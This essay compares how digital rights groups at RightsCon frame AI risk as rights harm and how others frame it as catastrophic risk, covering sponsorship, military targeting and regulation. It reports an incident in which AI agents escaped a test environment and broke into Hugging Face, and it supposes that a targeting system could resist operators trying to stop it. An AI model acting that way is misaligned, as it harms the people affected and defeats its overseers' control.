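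Attention to AI rose sharply at the June 2023 summit in San José, the first after ChatGPT's release. AI dominated the debate, with dozens of panels and speakers on its harms and on proposals to regulate it, according to Context's *AI to content moderation*. Yet AI was not among the three largest categories RightsCon reported that year, probably because many AI sessions were filed under other subjects, such as online hate.

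Courtney Radsch of UCLA, whose institute held two roundtables on AI regulation, argued that AI reinforces the power of big technology companies and turns more of life into data. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, acknowledged that AI carries risks and wanted human rights standards to guide it. The same week, talks on the EU's AI Act broke down in the European Parliament over police use of facial recognition.

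Three days before the summit opened, a group of UN human rights experts issued a joint statement calling for more transparency, oversight and regulation, and warning about AI-based biometric surveillance without people's knowledge or consent (OHCHR, *New and emerging technologies need urgent oversight and robust transparency*, 2023). For generative AI, they wanted rules requiring that people be told when media is synthetic and that the public be informed about training data and models (UN News, 2023). They also noted that content moderators often work in exploitative conditions, and urged restraint in collecting biometric data during humanitarian crises.

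The experts' firmest demand, in APP's *New technologies need urgent oversight, robust transparency*, was for "red lines" on systems that claim to recognize emotion or gender. At the summit, one of the experts, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, went further on spyware, proposing that companies be legally liable if they sell it to governments without human rights due diligence. This would give companies a strong financial reason to do the checks.

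The AI Act of 2024 contains versions of several of these demands. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic content and publish a summary of their training data, and employers and schools may not use emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. The Act has no general ban on gender recognition. The experts' statement probably had little influence on these rules, because committees of the European Parliament had voted for similar ones weeks earlier, in May 2023.

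### Languages, labor and distrust of regulation

AI systems work best in the languages that supply most of their training data, and RightsCon speakers described two opposite errors in other languages. A San José session looked at how AI moderation of Arabic content leads to censorship, according to Hivos' *RightsCon*. The Taipei panel on Hindi and Cambodian described tools that miss abuse. Correcting both errors requires better data and moderators who know the language, rather than a stricter or looser filter. A company may earn little in the markets where it would have to pay for these.

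The Indian organization IT for Change co-organized a Taipei session on this problem, "Is AI Silencing the South?", along with other sessions on AI governance and labor rights. Labor became a pressing subject for generative AI in January 2023, when *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labeled violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer. RightsCon's (2025) summary of the Taipei summit emphasizes the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few companies, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the ecological and social harms of AI.

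Participants in Taipei disagreed about what regulation could achieve. A panel on AI safety concluded that different regions would reach different agreements and that there would be no global one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Dispatch from RightsCon* (2025) reports that some speakers strongly opposed regulating online platforms and called it a tool of control "packaged as protection".

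That suspicion makes sense in countries where the state is the main threat. In *RightsCon Was Canceled, But There Was Still A Lot To Learn*, Nighat Dad describes a Zambian official who defended a new cybersecurity law in Lusaka in May 2026 as protection against scams and harmful speech. Zambian activists feared the government was about to silence critics before an election. A law that lets a regulator demand data from an AI company can protect users or expose dissidents, depending on who controls the regulator.

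### The AI sessions planned for Lusaka

The canceled 2026 program included several sessions on the burdens of AI and who bears them. The Digital Empowerment Foundation planned to discuss who bears the burdens of AI infrastructure in the Global South, according to Internet Society's *RightsCon 2026*. A session on data centers was to cover local conflicts over land, water, energy and taxes, and another was to examine AI in public services, according to Pulitzer Center's *Grantees, Fellows Will Tackle AI Accountability at RightsCon in Zambia* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington group, planned a roundtable on making AI tests global.

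Research ICT Africa (2026) intended to present a "Just AI" framework, with Access Now among its partners. It was also due to join a session on how American trade policy affects other countries' technology laws. Public Citizen, a US advocacy group and a partner in that session, had moderated one on AI and trade in Tunis in 2019. Trade agreements matter to AI regulation because some restrict governments from demanding a company's source code, which can make it harder for a regulator to inspect an algorithm.

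A side event on May 4 was to cover public participation in African AI policy. In the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026* (2026), the organizers object that governments often ask communities for their opinions after making the decision. The same objection applies to corporate due diligence when a company consults activists about a finished product, because they then have little chance to change it.

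### Do sponsors get credit without obligations?

Critics of company involvement object that the summit improves companies' reputations without binding them to anything. Access Now's *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025) supports the point about reputation. It offers sponsors the chance to "demonstrate their commitment to human rights", along with logos, introductions to participants and, for larger sponsors, private meeting rooms. OKF Germany noted that all the major technology companies sponsored the Taipei event but seemed to have a minimal presence there. If that impression is right, these companies received recognition while avoiding most questions.

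Attendance figures are less clear. The private sector's share of participants fell from 18% in 2018 to 8.8% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2025. But the summit had grown, so the number of company participants was only slightly lower in 2025 (about 420) than in 2018 (about 450). Both totals include participants from small privacy firms as well as large companies.

Access Now replies that companies with so much power should attend RightsCon and help pay for it. Companies provided 36% of its funding in 2020, according to RightsCon (2021). Staff have refused some sponsors, without naming them, and they pair any chief executive who speaks with someone from civil society or the media. Staff also complain that some companies lobby on an issue but cannot find a speaker to discuss it. Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* rules out guaranteed speaking roles or program slots in return for sponsorship. Microsoft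 and Global Affairs Canada both appear in a sponsorship pitch by Access Now (2020) and both hosted sessions that year, but this does not show that either bought its place on the program.

RightsCon's program seems to be independent of its sponsors. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sponsored the 2023 summit, where whistleblowers and former Twitter employees had a strong presence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru joined a panel in Taipei called "Tech giants and genocide". The concern about reputation remains, because companies can still gain credit from having their logos at the summit, and its independence probably increases that benefit.

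Dad makes a better case for letting companies in. She argues that RightsCon is one of the few remaining conferences where communities directly confront the people who build AI governance systems. Dad has a professional stake in engagement with companies because she is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions. Her point still has some support. In 2018, activists from eight countries met Facebook and demanded equal service everywhere, independent human rights audits in each country and regular data on performance.

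By that November, Facebook had published an outside assessment of its effects in Myanmar, and it later published assessments for a few other countries. These met part of the demand for audits. But UN investigators had criticized the company over Myanmar before the summit, and they probably had more influence than the summit did.

Microsoft's 2025 suspension of some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military is a clearer change in conduct. It followed an investigation by the *Guardian* and other media, not a RightsCon session. Access Now and other groups then asked the company for further due diligence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Access Now published a follow-up letter in May 2026, so Microsoft's sponsorship evidently did not stop it from criticizing the company in public.

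Companies can also reverse voluntary changes. NYU Stern's center reports that Meta and X have rolled back commitments on safety and reliable information. At a Taipei session described in ISHR's *RightsCon 2025*, human rights defenders found it hard to trust companies that made promises without taking concrete action. In October 2020, Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society together, because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

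On balance, inviting companies is easier to defend than selling them sponsorship. Activists can learn something from an hour with a company's engineers even if nobody makes a promise, while sponsorship brings them only money. The money matters, especially since the US froze foreign aid in 2025. RightsCon's support fund spent $216,656 that year to help 126 people attend, and sponsorship pays for some travel of this kind. But Access Now could also require each sponsor to send someone with authority over a product to answer the people it affects, and to report a year later on what changed. Neither its funding policy nor the 2026 sponsor pack contains such a condition.

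## Human rights harm and catastrophic risk: how the program defines AI risk

In the sessions on credit scores, facial recognition and due diligence, AI risk means the danger that a government or company will use a system in a way that violates people's rights. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, also use the term for catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control of it.

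### One targeting system, two kinds of risk

Both groups have reason to worry about an army that uses AI to pick targets. The software combines phone records, drone footage and other data to recommend people or buildings to strike, and an officer accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Amnesty International and others signed in June 2026, warns that AI systems used in warfare make violations of international law more likely, and points to harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. The laws of war require an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. The signatories argue that officers cannot meet these requirements at the speed AI allows. They cite reports that the US and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran in 48 hours, an average of one every 86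 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers can work at once, and the signatories concede that the precise role of AI in the strikes is unclear.

Someone who worries about catastrophic risk would ask what happens when two hostile armies rely on such software. If one system misclassifies a military exercise as an attack and the other responds within seconds, a war could spread before any commander understands why it started. A more capable system might also pursue its goal in ways its operators never intended and resist their attempts to stop it.

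| | Harm to human rights | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Civilians near a target and people the system tracks | Potentially everyone, including people far from the war |
| When? | Now, with each strike | Mostly in the future, and perhaps only once |
| What counts as evidence? | Testimony, casualty records, contracts, leaked documents | Tests of what the system can do, near misses, arguments about how it could fail |
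| Who is responsible? | The state, its commanders and the companies that supply them | Developers and rival governments, possibly with no single culprit |
| What should be done? | Stop the unlawful use, disclose it, prosecute and compensate | Test before deployment, limit what systems can do or control, agree on common limits |

The two groups also differ on what would fix the problem. Making the software reliable and fully obedient would remove much of the catastrophic risk, but an army could still order it to find civilians. The signatories of the joint statement deny that built-in guardrails or a "human in the loop" can currently make these systems acceptable. Someone focused on catastrophe might welcome both as partial protection.

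### What the session lists contain

The program lists for 2018 to 2020 support the claim that RightsCon treated AI risk mainly as harm to rights. No title under the AI theme in the 2018 and 2019 drafts, or anywhere in the 2020 list, mentions AI safety, existential risk or loss of control. Four sessions come closest to these topics.

In 2018, RightsCon listed "Machines That Learn: Can They Also Be Taught Human Values?", a session by the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group. The title describes what researchers call value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Given the host, the session may have focused more on ethics for business software than on controlling very powerful systems.

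The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss group, held a session that year on "peace time threats" and lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. This was probably the panel that, according to the Disruptive Competition Project, drew lessons from these weapons for automatically generated fake news. If so, the panel spent at least part of its hour on fake news, a familiar subject at RightsCon.

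The 2019 session had the most explicit title, "Value Alignment beyond AI: Co-designing a Moral Labyrinth (and taking one home!)". RightsCon lists Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as the host. Moral Labyrinth is an art project by Sarah Newman in which visitors walk paths made of written moral questions. The exercise illustrates that people must work out their own values before they can build them into a machine. That is part of the alignment problem, but the exercise leaves out the technical part, how to make a system keep to those values once someone has stated them.

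In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held a panel on how people's data "fuels autonomous weapons" and why it was not too late to stop them. RightsCon placed the panel under peacebuilding. Like those focused on catastrophic risk, the campaign wants to act early, with a treaty before the weapons become common. But the panel's title starts from personal data, a standard digital rights concern.

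Later programs are harder to characterize. The 2023 summit opened on June 5, six days after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that made preventing extinction from AI a global priority. RightsCon had planned to release its final program on May 22, before the statement appeared, so the program is unlikely to reflect it. RightsCon's guide to the summit, *What's on the agenda*, did mention the optimism and "foreboding" in the news when it introduced AI. The 2025 summit in Taipei had at least one panel on AI safety, the one that predicted regional agreements and no global one. Each of those summits had hundreds of sessions, so others may have touched on loss of control. The claim that the subject was absent is therefore safe only for the AI themes of 2018 and 2019 and for the 2020 program.

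For 2026, RightsCon had no category for AI safety, but its AI category was meant for sessions that look ahead and speculate about technologies that could "disrupt our social, political, and economic systems". A session on loss of control over AI would have fit there. The organizers evidently do not object to discussing the future, since RightsCon also had a category for futures and fiction, and in 2019 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility held a session on using futures methods in due diligence.

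These lists cannot show whether reviewers rejected sessions on catastrophic risk or hardly anyone proposed them. A lack of proposals is the more likely explanation for the early years, when people who worried about catastrophe mostly met at their own conferences. The requirement that sessions be "actionable" would have made acceptance harder for those who did apply.

### Why digital rights groups start with rights

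Most governments have already accepted human rights law. Campaigners can hold a government to a treaty it has ratified, while a new agreement on superintelligent AI could take years to negotiate. Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, a February 2025 response to the Paris summit on AI, cites UN General Assembly resolutions under which human rights law applies to the whole life of an AI system. But those resolutions do not bind states, and Access Now has complained that the two from 2024 cover only the "non-military domain". Campaigners against AI targeting in war therefore have to rely on the laws of war and human rights treaties.

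Rights violations also have victims who can testify, sue and correct the record. A refugee can describe a wrongful refusal, and a lawyer can ask a court to reverse it. Human extinction hasn't happened, so no one can testify about it. This difference matters at a summit where activists lead many of the sessions, because people affected by rights violations can speak for themselves and don't need an expert to predict the harm.

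The harms are happening now, and activists can often document them without access to a model's internals. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) also object that treating risk as a property of a model leaves AI companies and technical experts in charge of managing it, and puts questions about rights and remedy second. One of their two examples is an incident OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reports described a "rogue" agent, but investigators also identified several human design decisions that had contributed.

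Many groups also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. In *Global* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, Amnesty International called it ironic that some signatories run the companies building the technology. It said they should start with human rights due diligence. That October, more than 100 organizations wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, before his AI summit at Bletchley Park. They objected that the summit focused on speculative risks and marginalized the workers and communities AI already affected, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023).

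### Access Now on existential risk

Access Now opposes making existential risk central to AI policy. In its May 2023 guide, *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, the organization refers to "so-called existential risk" and urges readers to "focus on observable effects".

Access Now's 2024 paper *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* goes much further, describing the growing influence of groups aligned with effective altruism as a threat to rights-based governance. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on catastrophic risk. Access Now objects to the movement's billionaire backing, links some groups at its fringes to racist and eugenicist ideas, and considers even the moderate ones too utilitarian. It also complains of "fear-mongering over science fiction risks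 that will never materialize".

The objection to utilitarianism is the most substantial of these. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who ranks problems by this number will put AI catastrophe ahead of almost every present abuse, even if the 1% is a guess. Under human rights law, however, a government may not abandon a prisoner because it could save more people elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a related criticism of longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

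But a person can reject that kind of trade and still want to prevent a catastrophe. Extinction would violate the right to life of everyone alive, and many people who worry about it expect the danger within decades, so their case does not depend on distant generations. A group's funding is a good reason to check its arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

The prediction that these risks "will never materialize" was too confident. In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents acted outside the limits their developer had set and harmed an identifiable victim, though the incident was far from a catastrophe. In its 2026 statements on warfare and at the UN, Access Now does not repeat the prediction. It criticizes the companies and governments that are accelerating AI.

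### Where human rights law struggles

A human rights court usually needs a victim, a violation and a government that could have acted differently. It may have none of these before a catastrophe, because nobody has been harmed yet, and the court itself may not survive the event. The Toronto Declaration places great weight on remedy, but remedy is useless for a harm that nobody survives.

But human rights law also applies before harm occurs, and can require governments to prevent a danger they know about. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life, because an expert report had warned officials of the danger and they had not acted on it.

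Courts have also begun to address harm spread across a whole population. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case about climate policy, the same court refused to treat four individual women as victims but let their association sue, and it found a violation. An AI case would be harder. The Turkish officials had a report on a known hazard at a known place, and the Swiss case rested on decades of climate science. If experts disagreed about whether a future model could escape control, judges would have much less evidence and might reasonably leave the decision to parliament.

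Human rights law is a better guide to how governments should reduce catastrophic risk than to how large that risk is. It can require them to take credible warnings seriously and not to use mass surveillance as a safety measure, but technical tests are still needed to find out what a model can do.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk make people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then rated how much various risks concerned them.

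Participants were much more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The simplest version of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms therefore appears to be wrong for news readers.

Participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, which is not the same as following years of coverage, and the results may not hold in countries where people encounter AI mainly through the police or the welfare office. More importantly, participants could rate every risk as serious, while a minister with one bill to pass or a two-day summit to fill has to leave something out. The letter to Sunak was about this kind of choice, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

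The evidence from the summits is mixed. Bletchley Park concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models, as the letter's signatories complained. But when governments shifted toward growth and investment at the 2025 Paris summit, human rights did not benefit. Access Now blamed calls for deregulation and "innovation at all costs", and regretted that there was no meaningful space for a full discussion of risk. Economic competition is probably now a bigger obstacle than talk of extinction to regulating AI, whether to protect human rights or to prevent catastrophe.

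### Where the two concerns meet

Both groups want outsiders to examine AI systems. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Auditors need access to the model and its records whether they are checking for discrimination or cyberattack risks. But a bias audit compares results across groups of people, while a safety audit looks for the worst thing a model can do, so passing one audit is weak evidence that a system would pass the other.

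Incident reporting can also serve work on both human rights harm and catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incidents" to include deaths, serious disruptions of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face case shows why companies should have to report early. According to Domino and Weedon, OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent from the experiment on the internet in May, well before the public disclosure.

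Employees are often the first to know about such events, which gives both groups a reason to protect whistleblowers. In 2018, RightsCon had sessions on whistleblowing under its corporate accountability theme. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for protection when they raise concerns about risks. The risks they named ranged from deeper inequality to loss of control and extinction, and the same protection would cover all of them.

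Military AI has brought the two groups closest together. The 165 individuals who signed the Access Now statement include seven people listed as OpenAI staff and dozens from Google and Google DeepMind. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, known for research on why AI systems might seek power, signed it, as did Michael Bąk of AI Safety Asia. They signed as individuals, and agreeing to stop AI targeting does not commit them to the rest of Access Now's agenda. But their signatures show that some people who work on AI safety will support a demand framed in terms of international law.

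The signatories want companies to stop supplying AI for choosing human targets, and to withhold language models from military decisions until there is real accountability and human control. They want states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they use it in war. In Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, Daniel Leufer, the organization's policy lead on emerging technologies, accuses AI companies of "hollow ethical posturing" while they profit from military contracts. The demand on states is the more important one, because a refusal by one company would do little if a competitor took the contract.

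Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) is more open to new rules. It calls on states to clarify how existing law applies and to identify where they need new law. It warns mainly that armies may gradually come to accept less human judgment and treat a system's probabilities as legal assessments, leaving civilians with less protection.

### What digital rights groups asked for in 2026

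After the Lusaka summit was canceled, digital rights groups took their demands to other meetings, including the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) calls for binding standards on surveillance technology and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international law. It also calls for companies to develop and share models openly enough that poorer countries can build their own expertise.

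The two groups could disagree about openness. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a university in Nairobi can study and adapt the model without a company's permission. But the developer cannot recall the model if someone finds a way to use it for a major cyberattack. In its statement, Access Now acknowledges the need to balance openness with "necessary safeguards" but does not specify what that balance should be.

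APC (2026) warned governments in a Geneva keynote against treating AI as a blank slate. It argued that they were still trying to get digital governance right and should build on what they had learned from cooperation over the internet. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at its own Geneva event were frustrated that international bodies had created places for consultation but had not been transparent about how anyone's input affected the outcome.

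The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi then published an open letter, *Centering human rights in AI governance*, through MAP-AI, their joint project on participation in AI governance. Its summary, dated October 2, lists 80 endorsers, including organizations, academics and technologists. They welcome the attention to AI risk, including the concerns of company leaders and employees, and ask that these concerns "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that others have documented for years, such as biased outputs, exploited data workers, environmental damage and unlawful military uses. This position is more conciliatory than Access Now's in 2024.

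The letter makes three main recommendations. First, governments should base both their own AI rules and international cooperation on human rights law, and leading companies should commit to the UN Guiding Principles and similar standards. Second, governments should not use urgency as an excuse to write laws without public participation. Third, countries should develop several connected initiatives instead of one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator.

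People who worry about catastrophic risk have most reason to object to the last of these. A patchwork of rules is tolerable when lawmakers can close a gap later and compensate the people it harmed. If the gap lets one developer lose control of a dangerous system, it may be too late to correct it. But governments could use a powerful global regulator for censorship or surveillance, and countries may never agree to create one. A narrow treaty on the few most dangerous capabilities, alongside the initiatives MAP-AI wants, would address much of the objection without giving one body control over all of AI.
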